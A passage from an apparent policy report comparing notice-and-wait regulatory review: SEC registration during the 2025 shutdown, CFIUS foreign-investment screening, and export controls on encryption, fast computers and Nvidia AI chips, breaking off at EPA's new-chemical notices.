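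The SEC's staff also warned companies to make any necessary changes before removing the delaying language, and said it might ask for amendments even after a registration statement had taken effect. If the government reopened during the 20 days, comments could arrive while a company was presenting its offer to investors. Gibson Dunn's *Post-Shutdown Guidance for Registration Statements* (2025) explains that when the government did reopen, the staff did not require companies to restore the delaying language, and their statements would still take effect after 20 days.

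Unfinished reviews even led to some additional disclosure. Davis Polk recommended that a company warn investors that the SEC had not finished reading the document and that its later comments could require significant changes. Gossamer had given a similar warning in 2019.

### What so few offerings can show

There were too few shutdown IPOs to show whether staff review improves disclosure. Suppose that the ordinary chance of a class action after an IPO is 15%, the middle of the range Platt gives, and that skipping the end of the review doubles it to 30%. Eight IPOs would then lead to about one lawsuit at the ordinary rate and two or three at the doubled rate. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The 30 IPO filings would be a somewhat better sample, but they came mostly from very small companies, whose shares may do badly for reasons unrelated to the SEC.

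The offerings that actually went without review are not much more informative. Listed companies could sell additional shares without receiving comments, and Davis Polk thought this reasonable if the staff probably would not have reviewed the filing anyway. If the disclosure in those filings was as good as usual, that would show only that companies behave normally when they skip a review they did not expect.

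The shutdowns are better evidence about what companies and their advisers want. For several weeks in 2025, a company could rely on the 20-day rule and keep its freedom over the price, with no SEC staff available to delay it. Most still chose to wait. Those that went ahead had usually been through much of the review already, which the stock exchanges required for IPOs. A reviewer can therefore keep its influence after it stops working, at least for a few weeks, when private firms have built its approval into their own procedures. A permanent absence might be different, because the exchanges could not keep asking companies to resolve SEC comments if the SEC no longer wrote any.

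A larger test is possible. In May 2026, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the staff to recommend ways to modernize the IPO process, according to *Chairman Atkins Seeks Comments on IPO Modernization* (2026). Platt suggested abolishing staff review of IPOs or, more modestly, letting companies opt out. The SEC could allow the opt-out by changing the pricing rule to cover any registration statement that "becomes" effective, which would make the 2025 relief permanent. Many more companies might then use the 20-day route, including some that had never received a comment. But the route might attract both careful and reckless companies, so a simple comparison with companies that chose review would still be misleading.

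The SEC has also proposed letting more listed companies use a type of registration that takes effect immediately, with no staff review. Davis Polk's *SEC proposes reforms to registered offerings and public company reporting framework* says companies would qualify after 12 months of public reporting. If the SEC adopts this rule, researchers could compare companies just short of 12 months with companies just past it. The two groups should be much alike, but only the first would have to wait. The comparison would measure the combined effect of the wait and the review, for companies whose regular reports already tell investors most of what they need to know.

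## How foreign investors respond to review by CFIUS

Congress did not give the SEC a veto over new share issues, but the agency gained one in practice. In foreign-investment review, the President has a formal veto but rarely uses it. Investors filed 2,263 full notices with CFIUS between 2016 and 2025, and Presidents issued decisions on nine of them, according to CFIUS's 2025 annual report. Many more deals changed or fell through in private talks before reaching the President.

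President Ford created CFIUS in 1975 with little authority to stop a deal. In 1987, the Japanese company Fujitsu gave up its plan to buy Fairchild Semiconductor after fierce opposition from US officials and chipmakers, as Abdelhady recounts in *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment*. Opponents complained that the government had no legal authority to forbid the deal, and Congress granted that authority the next year. This is a rare example of a company yielding to official objections when the government had no formal veto. But it is only one case, it happened during a trade dispute, and Fujitsu may have worried about its other business in the United States.

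### Two ways to file

An investor can file either a short declaration or a full notice. A declaration should generally be no longer than five pages and has no filing fee. CFIUS has to respond to it within 30 days by clearing the deal, asking for a full notice, opening a review itself, or saying that it cannot reach a conclusion.

A full notice usually carries a fee and requires much more information, including side agreements and personal details of the buyer's directors. If CFIUS still has questions after the 45-day review, it can investigate for up to 45 more days, with one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. If it finds a risk that no conditions would resolve, it can send the deal to the President, who must publicly announce a decision within 15 days.

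CFIUS uses nearly all the time it has. In 2025, the median declaration took 30 days. The median full notice took 45 days if it closed in the review stage and 91 days if it went to investigation. These figures exclude days when government shutdowns paused the deadlines. So even an investor with a harmless deal should expect to wait for the whole period.

Until 2018, filing was voluntary, and CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreign investor control, which excluded many investments in startups. Kateeva, a California maker of equipment for printing display screens, struggled to find enough American money to expand. In 2016 it raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including two large display manufacturers. Its founders and senior engineers later began to leave, and some of its manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China. *Should Governments Restrict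 Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) uses the case to show that foreign investment can fund startups that lack domestic capital but can also risk moving their technology abroad.

The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) extended review to some minority investments and made some filings mandatory. In November 2018, a pilot program began requiring declarations for certain investments in companies that work with "critical technologies," at first in 27 listed industries. Permanent rules followed in 2020, and they also require a filing when a foreign government has a substantial interest in an investor that is acquiring a substantial interest in a company with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The parties must file at least 30 days before they close the deal.

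### Why investors file voluntarily

Most declarations are still voluntary, and only 51 of the 140 that CFIUS assessed in 2025 were mandatory. Investors file the others mainly for the safe harbor that comes with clearance. They can lose that protection if they give CFIUS false information or seriously breach an agreement with it. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that the Committee's power to call in a deal never expires, so a buyer without clearance could have to sell a company it has owned for years.

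For most unreported deals, that risk is small. In 2025, CFIUS identified thousands of unreported transactions that might have fallen under its authority. It looked into 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. A buyer with no obvious security problem may reasonably choose not to file, to save time and legal fees. A Chinese buyer of a chip designer would face a much higher chance of an inquiry and could lose the whole investment.

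Foreign investors have a reason to file voluntarily with CFIUS because a cleared deal is almost entirely safe from later action by the Committee. Firms would have little reason to file voluntarily under merger law, because the agencies can still sue after the waiting period ends. If the government could never undo a deal, the protection from CFIUS clearance would be worthless, and the Committee would probably have to rely on mandatory filings.

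### When CFIUS reaches no conclusion

CFIUS sometimes responds to a declaration by saying that it cannot reach a conclusion, which lawyers call the "CFIUS shrug," according to LexBlog. The Committee neither clears nor blocks the deal, and it does not impose conditions or require a full notice. The parties may then close, even if the filing was mandatory, under the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile. However, they have no protection if the Committee changes its mind.

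This happened to 11 of the 140 declarations in 2025, or about 8%, which was also the average from 2020 to 2025. It was much more common at first, happening to 12 of 20 declarations in 2018 and about a third of those in 2019.

CFIUS does not appear to publish what these investors do next. They can close without protection, file a full notice, or drop the deal. The costs used in the earlier example suggest how they might choose. Suppose a forced sale would cost the investor $60 million, and a full notice would cost $1 million in fees and 90 days of delay at $50,000 a day, or $5.5 million in total. If the chance of a forced sale is 2%, the expected loss is $1.2 million, and the investor should close without protection. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $6 million, and the full notice is slightly cheaper. (This leaves out the chance that the full review itself goes badly.)

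These investors face something close to notice-and-wait review without a veto. They told the government about the deal and waited, and nobody refused permission. If nearly all of them closed within days, that would suggest official silence does little to deter investment, even when a distant threat of intervention remains. But CFIUS could have asked any of them for a full notice and chose not to, so they are probably not the investors with the most worrying plans.

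### Conditions and withdrawals

The full notices show how much the Committee achieves without the President.

| Full notices filed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All notices | 207 |
| Went to investigation | 114 |
| Withdrawn and filed again | 51 |
| Withdrawn and abandoned over security concerns or conditions | 7 |
| Withdrawn and abandoned for commercial reasons | 3 |
| Cleared under an agreement that reduced a security risk | 15 |
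| Prohibited by the President | 2 |

Apart from the three commercial decisions, 24 deals ended in an agreement, an abandonment or a prohibition, and only two needed an order from the President. Earlier years look similar. CFIUS's *Filing Guidance* reports that from 2022 to 2024, the Committee cleared 82% of deals without conditions and 13% with them. The parties abandoned 5%, and CFIUS referred 0.3% to the President.

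The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) puts the share of notices with conditions at 12% in both 2024 and 2025. For 2025, that is 25 notices. The table shows only 15 because CFIUS also counts conditions attached to deals that did not go ahead. For example, when a foreign owner has agreed to sell a company, CFIUS may impose temporary safeguards until the sale is complete.

Of the 61 withdrawals, 58 came after an investigation had begun. In most cases, CFIUS had told the parties that the deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's conditions. Withdrawing and refiling starts a new review period. Congress set the deadlines to limit how long CFIUS could take, but an investor will often give up that protection when the alternative is a referral to the President. Merging companies refile for much the same reason.

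Agreements with CFIUS can affect how a company operates long after the sale. An agreement may bar the foreign owner from seeing certain technical information, require particular facilities to stay in the United States, or put a government-approved director on the board. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and its member agencies made 40 site visits that year. Merger review can also lead to lasting obligations, but the HSR waiting period imposes none by itself.

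CFIUS changes a far larger share of the deals it reviews than the antitrust agencies do. The 207 notices included at least 37 repeat filings, so they covered at most 170 separate deals. CFIUS or the President visibly affected the outcome of 24 deals, or at least 14% of the total. The antitrust agencies took enforcement action against about 0.8% of eligible mergers in fiscal year 2025. The veto could explain part of this difference, but the results would probably have differed even if both reviewers had the same powers. Every large merger has to be reported unless an exemption applies, while foreign investors often file because they already expect a security concern.

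The 2025 figures also come from an unusual year. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) suggests that the long government shutdown increased refilings and reduced inquiries into unreported deals. Kirkland & Ellis notes that abandonments rose, including those over national security. Presidents also made four decisions in 2024 and 2025, after none in the previous three years. *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang, 2023) describes a longer trend of expanding security reviews, which led parties to renegotiate many deals and governments to block some.

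### Investments that never happened

Counts of withdrawn notices leave out investors who stayed away entirely. A 2007 change in the law gives some idea of how many did. The President had been able to block foreign takeovers since 1988, but CFIUS had approved 98% of the investments notified to it without a full investigation. After a state-owned Dubai company's purchase of operations at US ports caused a political dispute, Congress passed the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007, which brought closer oversight by Congress, more demanding conditions and stronger penalties. In the following years, CFIUS investigated about 45% of the deals it reviewed.

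Researchers used this change in a difference-in-differences study of listed US companies from 1990 to 2016. They compared 61 industries that CFIUS identified as important to national security with all other industries, counting only foreign purchases of majority stakes for at least $100 million. After the Act, the chance that a foreign buyer would take over a company in a given year fell by about half a percentage point more in the security-related industries than elsewhere. The average chance of a takeover in the sample was 2.1% a year.

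Takeovers by American buyers, which the Act did not affect, did not fall similarly. Foreign purchases worth less than $100 million, which were less likely to give the investor control, did not either. The effect was about four times as large for companies with many patents as for those with few. These results make it unlikely that buyers had simply lost interest in the industries concerned.

The study examines nearly the reverse of the 2001 merger exemption, because officials began examining deals more closely and the number of deals fell. In both cases, the government already had the power to stop a deal, but the chance that it would use that power changed. The 2007 Act also meant longer waits and costlier conditions, and we cannot tell from the study how much each contributed to the decline.

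The 2018 reform had a larger measured effect on a narrower group. Paine and colleagues report a separate study by Paine, which found that after the reform, Chinese venture capital firms backed about 39% fewer startups in industries subject to mandatory filing, relative to other industries.

Other investors did not make up for the loss. The number of startups receiving venture funding in the affected industries fell by 10%, although Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10% of funding rounds. Even if every startup that lost a Chinese backer had gone without funding, the number would have fallen by only about 4% (39% of 10%), so the rest of the decline must have come from deals that had no Chinese investor. US firms that had previously invested alongside Chinese ones cut their investment in US startups by about 29%, compared with their investment abroad.

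Paine suggests that some of these firms had valued their Chinese partners' help in reaching the Chinese market. Before the reform, US biotechnology startups with Chinese investors were 22% more likely to register drug trials in China than those without. After the reform, startups that already had Chinese investors found it harder to raise money, and some biotechnology companies suspended drug projects or licensed them to other firms.

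There is also some evidence of a security benefit. Before the reform, when a US and a Chinese biotechnology startup shared a Chinese investor and worked on similar treatments, they tended to make progress together. Afterwards this link weakened, and the Chinese startups fell further behind. One would expect this if the investors had been passing on technical knowledge, but it does not prove that the knowledge threatened national security.

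CFIUS may not have caused all of the decline in Chinese investment. The United States was also tightening controls on technology exports and raising tariffs on Chinese goods, which affected some of the same industries. *Selective Scrutiny*, an event study of technology acquisitions from 2013 to 2023, also found that Chinese companies sharply reduced their US purchases after the 2018 reform, while companies from allied countries did not cut back to a similar extent. FIRRMA does not single out China, so the difference probably reflects how likely investors thought CFIUS was to object. A general worsening of relations between the two countries could have had the same result.

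### Investing without a board seat

Investors can sometimes avoid review by accepting fewer rights. Under the 2018 reform, CFIUS can review a minority stake in a sensitive company if the investor gets a board seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a role in important decisions on matters such as critical technology. A foreign investor that buys a small stake without any of these rights can generally avoid a filing. So can many limited partners, who invest in a venture fund but do not manage it.

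The venture capital industry lobbied to protect passive investment from CFIUS review. NVCA's *Foreign Investment Bill and its Impact on the VC and Startup Ecosystem* says that changes to the bill went a long way toward doing so, though the trade group still expected the law to affect how investors structured their deals. There seems to be no public count of investors who gave up a board seat or access to technology to avoid review.

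Another possible way around the rules was to buy shares immediately and postpone control rights until CFIUS had finished its review. In 2023, CFIUS clarified that this would not delay a mandatory filing. If an investor receives 25% of a company on July 1 and control only after the review, the deal counts as completed on July 1, and the parties must file by June 1. Covington (2023) warned that this could have broad implications for some venture financings, which often happen in stages. CFIUS also confirmed that it could ask for details of every foreign limited partner, even if a fund had promised to keep their identities private. Like the merger rules, FIRRMA covers arrangements designed to evade review.

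A foreign investor that avoids review by giving up its board seat and its access to technical information loses the rights that worried Congress, so the rule changes the investment in a useful way even though nobody reviews it. In merger law, by contrast, a buyer that avoids review by lowering its price still gets the same company. The benefit depends on the investor actually being passive, and officials would have difficulty detecting informal conversations with a startup's engineers.

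### Who could stop the U.S. Steel deal

In December 2023, Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel for about $14.9 billion. The companies filed with CFIUS, whose members could not agree whether conditions would resolve the security risks. CFIUS referred the deal to President Joe Biden, who blocked it in January 2025.

U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel went to court within days of Biden prohibiting their merger. Their *Petition for Review* (2025) accused Biden and CFIUS of corrupting the review to serve the President's "personal political agenda." It noted that Japan was one of the closest US allies and argued that the law gave the President carefully limited powers. The companies had little chance of getting a judge to reconsider the security question itself. Takiguchi (2026), in *Economic Security as National Security*, identifies two barriers to such a review, including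 Supreme Court precedent that shields the President's actions. Unlike a merging company facing the FTC, Nippon Steel had to challenge a prohibition that was already in force.

The deal survived because the presidency changed hands. Donald Trump ordered a new review in April 2025 and allowed the purchase in June, provided the companies signed a national security agreement. They also gave the government a "golden share," which lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving U.S. Steel's headquarters out of Pittsburgh. The CFIUS annual report lists one agreement that followed a new review of a deal filed in 2024 and prohibited in 2025. The report does not name companies, but those details match this case.

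The buyer, the target and the law were the same in January and June, but the two Presidents were not judging identical proposals. Nippon Steel had offered more in the meantime, including larger investments in U.S. Steel's plants. CFIUS ran the review and negotiated the terms, but the President held the veto, so the Committee could not approve the deal over Biden's objection or keep it blocked once Trump was willing to accept it. Nippon Steel kept bargaining even after the formal prohibition, and the veto changed the terms of the purchase but did not prevent it.

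## What exporters built under notice and under licensing

Export controls can change the product itself, while CFIUS can change who owns a company and on what terms. Officials usually define a controlled item by a technical limit, such as a maximum computer speed or encryption key length, so a company that designs its own products can choose to stay below it. Doing so changes what the customer gets, whereas pricing a merger just below the filing threshold does not.

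### Exporting without a licence

A licence exception lets an exporter who meets certain conditions ship a controlled item without the Commerce Department licence ordinarily needed. For three groups of products, those conditions have included giving notice and waiting.

| | Strong encryption, from 2000 | Fast computers, 1998–2001 | AI chips, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30 days | 10 days | 25 days |
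| What one notice covers | A product, whoever buys it | A proposed export | Shipments of the listed items to one buyer, up to a stated quantity |
| If officials do not object | The company may export to nongovernment buyers | The company may ship on the eleventh day | The company may ship once it has a confirmation number |
| How officials can stop the export | By telling the company that it may not use the exception | By a written objection from any reviewing agency, which makes a licence necessary | By requiring a licence |

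The government kept its power to refuse under all of these exceptions. The Commerce office in charge was the Bureau of Export Administration, which became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2002.

### Strong encryption at home, weak encryption abroad

Encryption scrambles data with a secret key, and an attacker with no better method has to try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a network of computers testing 2 million keys a second could try them all in less than a week. The same network would need far longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

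In the 1990s, US companies could sell strong encryption at home but generally needed a licence to export it. Officials readily approved mass-market software with 40-bit keys, so companies made a weaker edition for foreign customers. Netscape's browser came in a 128-bit edition for the United States and a 40-bit one for most other countries. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke the 40-bit encryption in eight days, using idle time on about 120 computers.

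Some companies built the details of the policy into their software. The export edition of Lotus Notes, an office email program, used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of the bits along in a form that only the US government could read, so officials had only 40 bits left to guess. After the government relaxed the rules for banks, browser makers added a feature that let exported browsers switch from 40-bit to 128-bit keys when they connected to a server with a special certificate.

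The government also made exporting easier for companies whose products allowed someone to recover a user's key. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how it later retreated from this policy. The Commerce Department removed one licence exception for such products as obsolete in 2008, according to the Federal Register's *Encryption Simplification* (2008).

In fiscal year 2000, officials processed 1,094 licence applications for encryption exports and denied nine, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). The rules changed partway through that year, so the count is not a clean measure of the old system. It also doesn't measure the main effect of licensing, which was on what companies designed, because a company that already knew what officials would approve had little reason to apply for anything else.

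### The 2000 rule

In December 1998, the government began allowing some encryption exports after a technical review (Federal Register, 1998). In January 2000, it extended this to keys of any length. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), a company could export to any nongovernment buyer outside the embargoed countries 30 days after it filed a complete request for review, unless the bureau told it otherwise. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, except for ordinary retail products.

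The bureau wrote that the review was meant to classify products, "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction." The bureau could still suspend a company's use of the exception if, for example, the company failed to supply information. A company could lengthen the keys in a product that had already been reviewed, without another review, if one of its officers certified in a letter that nothing else about the encryption had changed. For many products, replacing the weak edition with a strong one therefore took very little paperwork.

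Companies responded quickly, and by the end of September 2000 the bureau had processed 680 review requests covering 1,077 items with keys longer than 64 bits. Licence applications for the fiscal year fell by 37%. Microsoft and Netscape were soon offering 128-bit browsers to most of the world.

The market also favored stronger products by then. People were starting to shop and bank online, 40-bit keys had become easy to break, and companies in other countries could sell strong encryption themselves. US vendors might have abandoned the weak editions anyway. But they had been selling the strong edition to Americans for years, so they had the technology and a reason to use it. The export rule most likely explains why they did not sell it to foreign customers during those years.

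Market pressure helps explain why the government changed the rule. US firms had lobbied hard for the change, and the government said it had taken account of demand and advances in technology. Demand made strong encryption worth exporting, and the new rule let companies export it without applying for a licence.

The 30-day wait does not seem to have held many vendors back, since they submitted hundreds of strong encryption products while it applied. In October 2000, a second rule under the same title removed the wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries. BIS later replaced it for less sensitive products elsewhere.

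### Weak keys that outlasted the rule

When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the server a list of the encryption methods it can use, and the server chooses one. In the 1990s, servers had to support weak "export-grade" methods to communicate with exported browsers. Many servers still supported them in 2015, although browsers almost never needed them.

That March, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server could alter the browser's request to ask for export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit key, the old export limit for keys used to set up a connection. Because of a programming error, several browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted the weak key even though they had asked for a strong one. The attacker could break the key within hours for about $100 in rented computing time, then read or change the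 traffic between browser and server. More than a third of encrypted websites still supported the weak keys.

Two months later, researchers announced a related attack called Logjam. It exploited a weakness in the way the browser and server agreed on a method, not a programming error in the browser. The attacker again switched the connection to a 512-bit export setting. Of the vulnerable servers, 82% used the same 512-bit number for this setting. After a week of calculations on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. They could attack about 7% of the secure sites among the million most popular.

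Licensing had therefore left products with a security problem that still affected Americans as well as foreigners 15 years after the government relaxed the rules. Software companies and website operators share the blame, since they could have removed the weak methods at any time after 2000. But a company that only has to wait before exporting has no need to build a weaker version.

### Ten days' notice for fast computers

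In 1996, the government stopped requiring licences for moderately fast computers sold to civilian buyers in about 50 countries of concern, including China, Russia, India and Israel. An exporter could ship a machine rated between 2,000 and 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) without a licence if it determined that the buyer was a civilian.

Exporters sometimes got this wrong. In 1997, several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military buyer in China without a licence. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that 16 IBM machines ended up at the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing center.

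The defense act for fiscal 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department of each proposed sale in this range. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) sets out the procedure. The bureau sent each notice to the other reviewing agencies within 24 hours, and they had nine days to respond. Officials could not pause the count. If any agency objected in writing, the notice became a licence application. Otherwise the exporter could check for clearance by telephone and ship on the eleventh day.

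Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, studied the first 13 months. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports these outcomes.

| Outcome of notices, February 1998 to March 1999 | Number |
|---|---|
| Notices reviewed | 938 |
| Allowed without a licence | 828 |
| Returned because they were incomplete | 9 |
| Turned into licence applications | 101 |
| – Licence approved | 16 |
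| – Licence denied | 6 |
| – Application returned without a decision | 79 |

GAO points out that returning an application without a decision blocked the export, because the exporter now needed a licence and did not have one. If returned applications are included, the objections stopped 85 exports, about 9% of those notified, although officials formally denied only six. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) shows a similar pattern for fiscal year 1999. Among notices that had drawn an objection, officials approved 23 applications, denied five and returned 113.

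Objections depended heavily on the buyer's country. Agencies objected to 59 of the 503 notices for China (about 12%) and 21 of the 39 for India (about 54%). The objections for India were mainly due to sanctions that followed its nuclear tests in May 1998. Many of the Chinese cases involved telecommunications companies that officials believed had close ties to the military.

The notices also gave officials a second look at some existing customers. Nine of the proposed exports that drew objections were for buyers that had previously received fast computers without a licence. Officials approved one of these applications and returned the other eight. The Commerce Department argued that nine was a tiny number, about 2.6% of such earlier exports. GAO agreed that the number was small but thought the cases showed that notice could identify suspect buyers.

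### What computer exporters did

According to GAO, some exporters canceled their licence applications and instead supplied machines below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed neither a notice nor a licence. In other cases the buyer canceled the order or changed the machine's speed or planned use. GAO does not say how often each happened.

The timing suggests that the exporters were reacting to the prospect of licensing. They had already given notice of the faster machine and were prepared to wait ten days. They switched to a slower one after an agency objected, when they would otherwise have needed a licence that they might not get. Other exporters may have offered a slower machine from the start to avoid giving notice, but they would not appear in these records.

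If so, they did not reduce total sales. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Report* (1999) counts 390 computers above 2,000 MTOPS exported to countries of concern in the first year under the act, up from 279 in the previous calendar year. Exports grew under the ten-day wait, but they might have grown even more without it, because computers were getting faster and more of them crossed the fixed threshold each month.

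Officials had less success checking what happened after the sale. The act required them to visit every computer exported above 2,000 MTOPS. By the time of GAO's report, they had completed 104 visits for the 390 machines exported in the first year, and had checked only one of the 191 machines sent to China. In another check, not yet complete, they found that two computers might have gone to a military user. An exporter or buyer that got through the ten-day review could therefore expect little scrutiny afterwards, at least in China.

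### Limits that followed the machines

The government kept raising its speed limits as ordinary computers improved. In July 1999, it announced new limits of 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones. Another of GAO's *Export Controls* reports found that these roughly matched the speeds of two kinds of Intel-based computer due on the market the following July, one with four processors (6,250 MTOPS) and one with eight (12,251). McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a similar case in 2002, when the licence limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS, the speed of a popular server with 32 processors.

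Here officials fitted the limits to products that companies already planned to sell. The government had promised to review the limits every six months, so a manufacturer had little reason to design a slower computer for export when it could wait for the limit to rise. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the speed that had required notice in 1998.

The notice requirement disappeared in the same way. On March 20, 2001, the computer speed at which exporters had to give notice rose to 85,000 MTOPS, the speed at which they already needed a licence, so no computers were left that required notice but not a licence.

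Buyers could also get around the limits without the manufacturer's help by connecting many slower computers and dividing a calculation among them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the licence limit for a single machine was 28,000. Clusters were easier to build than to run, because users had to manage much of the work by hand. Even so, GAO concluded that controls on individual machines could not keep this much computing power from countries of concern.

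### Chips just below the limit

With AI chips, the government tightened the limits, and Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, repeatedly designed new chips to fit them. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell chips to China if they exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both, so for China the company made the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It later made a similar version of its faster H100, called the H800.

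A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new limits were based on two measures of the chip itself rather than on the connection between chips. Total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, which keeps companies from avoiding the limit by selling several small, efficient chips in place of a large one.

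The rule divided data-center chips into three groups. The most powerful, with a score of 4,800 or more, needed a licence, as did some smaller chips with a very high density. A middle group qualified for an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), under which the exporter had to give 25 days' notice. Export Compliance Daily (2023) called the chips in this group "gray-zone" chips. Chips below the middle group needed neither a licence nor notice.

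The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the procedure in *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*. Exporters file the notice on the licence application form and must include the chip's two scores and a data sheet showing how they designed and marketed it. On the twenty-fifth day, the bureau's online system issues either a confirmation number or an instruction to apply for a licence. The day count stops if government funding lapses.

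Nvidia soon prepared three data-center chips for China. All of them fell just outside the middle group.

| Chip | Processing score | Density | Limit it stayed below |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Score of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2, for chips scoring at least 1,600 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Score of 1,600 |

Nvidia thus designed these chips to avoid notice as well as licensing. In November 2023, it told investors it was working on products for every regulatory category, including some that would need no advance notice.

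The H20 suggests how much performance Nvidia would give up for this. A chip of the same size, about 814 square millimeters, could have scored nearly 4,800 and still qualified for the notice procedure, but Nvidia gave up about half of that. Saving 25 days would be a poor reason to give up so much, particularly since one notice could cover repeated shipments to the same buyer.

The risk of refusal is a better explanation. In guidance that December, BIS stressed that it might bar a chip from the exception even if the chip met all the technical limits, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024). The lawyers McClafferty and Mince (2024) also warned exporters in *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements* not to expect routine approval at the end of the 25 days. Nvidia would have had to design the chip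 and find a buyer before learning whether officials objected.

Nvidia partly made up for the H20's lower processing score by giving it faster memory than the H100. Memory speed often determines how fast a chatbot can produce text, and the 2023 limits did not cover it.

Nvidia's gaming cards are better evidence that companies also want to avoid the notice itself. The RTX 4090 scored about 5,300, but it qualified for the notice procedure because Nvidia had not designed it for data centers. For China, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D, which scored about 4,700, only about 11% lower, and needed no notice. A procedure that requires the buyer's name is also poorly suited to a card that shops sell to thousands of people. Avoiding the paperwork and the wait might have been enough reason for Nvidia to lower the score.

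### A letter instead of a window

A chip below every published limit can still need a licence, because the Commerce Department can impose that requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter. The letter may cover a particular item, buyer or destination, and the department does not have to publish it or change the rule for other companies first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* gives an older example. An exporter needs a licence for a computer that would not otherwise require one if the bureau has individually informed the exporter that the machine will be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles.

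Officials can act quickly with these letters. Nvidia received one about the A100 and H100 in August 2022, more than a month before the government published its first limits on AI chips. In May 2025, the government sent letters to the makers of chip-design software restricting their sales to China. It withdrew the letters about five weeks later.

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Officials said the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its connections to other chips, so Nvidia could not avoid it by lowering the processing score again. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 inventory and orders it could no longer use.

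The letter shows how little protection a published limit gives an exporter. Nvidia had built the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule and had been selling it for about a year before the letter arrived. Using the notice procedure might not have helped. Under the earlier computer rules, an exporter that waited ten days and received no objection still had to meet other licence requirements, such as those for weapons-related buyers. Neither procedure gave exporters a safe harbor comparable to the one CFIUS gives investors.

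The policy then changed several times. In the summer of 2025, the government agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering licences for such sales case by case, provided the chip scored below 21,000 and its memory speed was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. (Export controls now reach AI models as well, since the government restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026.)

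The H200 scores about 15,800 and was already on sale elsewhere. Nvidia did not have to design a special version for China because the government had set the new limits above an existing product, as it had often done with computers. The exporter still needs a licence, so the new limits change the risk of refusal but do not restore the notice system.

### Similar waits, different products

The encryption and chip exceptions had waits of about the same length. Encryption companies used their exception to export the strong products they already sold at home, while Nvidia made weaker chips to avoid the notice procedure. If the wait had been the main obstacle, Nvidia and the encryption companies should have behaved more alike.

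Encryption exporters and chip exporters faced very different chances of refusal. The bureau had said it did not intend to use the encryption review to block exports, but it warned chip exporters that it might refuse even a chip that met the limits. In the earlier inequality, the cost of waiting was small for both, but the expected loss from a challenge was much larger for chips. The same explanation fits the computer exporters who switched to slower machines only after an objection.

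The comparison has some problems. An encryption company filed once for a product and could then sell it to almost anyone, while a chip exporter had to file for each buyer. The chip rules also applied to fewer and more sensitive destinations. And BIS does not appear to publish how many chip notices it receives or how many it turns into licence applications, so outsiders cannot measure the risk Nvidia was avoiding.

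The encryption export rules after 2000 are the closest of the three cases to notice and wait without a veto. Officials learned what companies planned to export and had 30 days to study it, but seem to have rarely stopped an export. They may have privately asked for some changes, but companies generally exported the products they had wanted to export all along.

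## Similar reviews with and without power to refuse

Reviewers of new chemicals, hospital mergers and health-insurance premiums differ in their power to refuse similar plans, which allows a rough comparison that the four main regimes cannot provide. The chemical review is also the closest older counterpart to reviewing an AI model before release.

### Ninety days' notice for a new chemical

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical. The notice described the chemical, the production process, the expected sales and uses, and any test results the company already had. If EPA did not act in that time, the company could start production.

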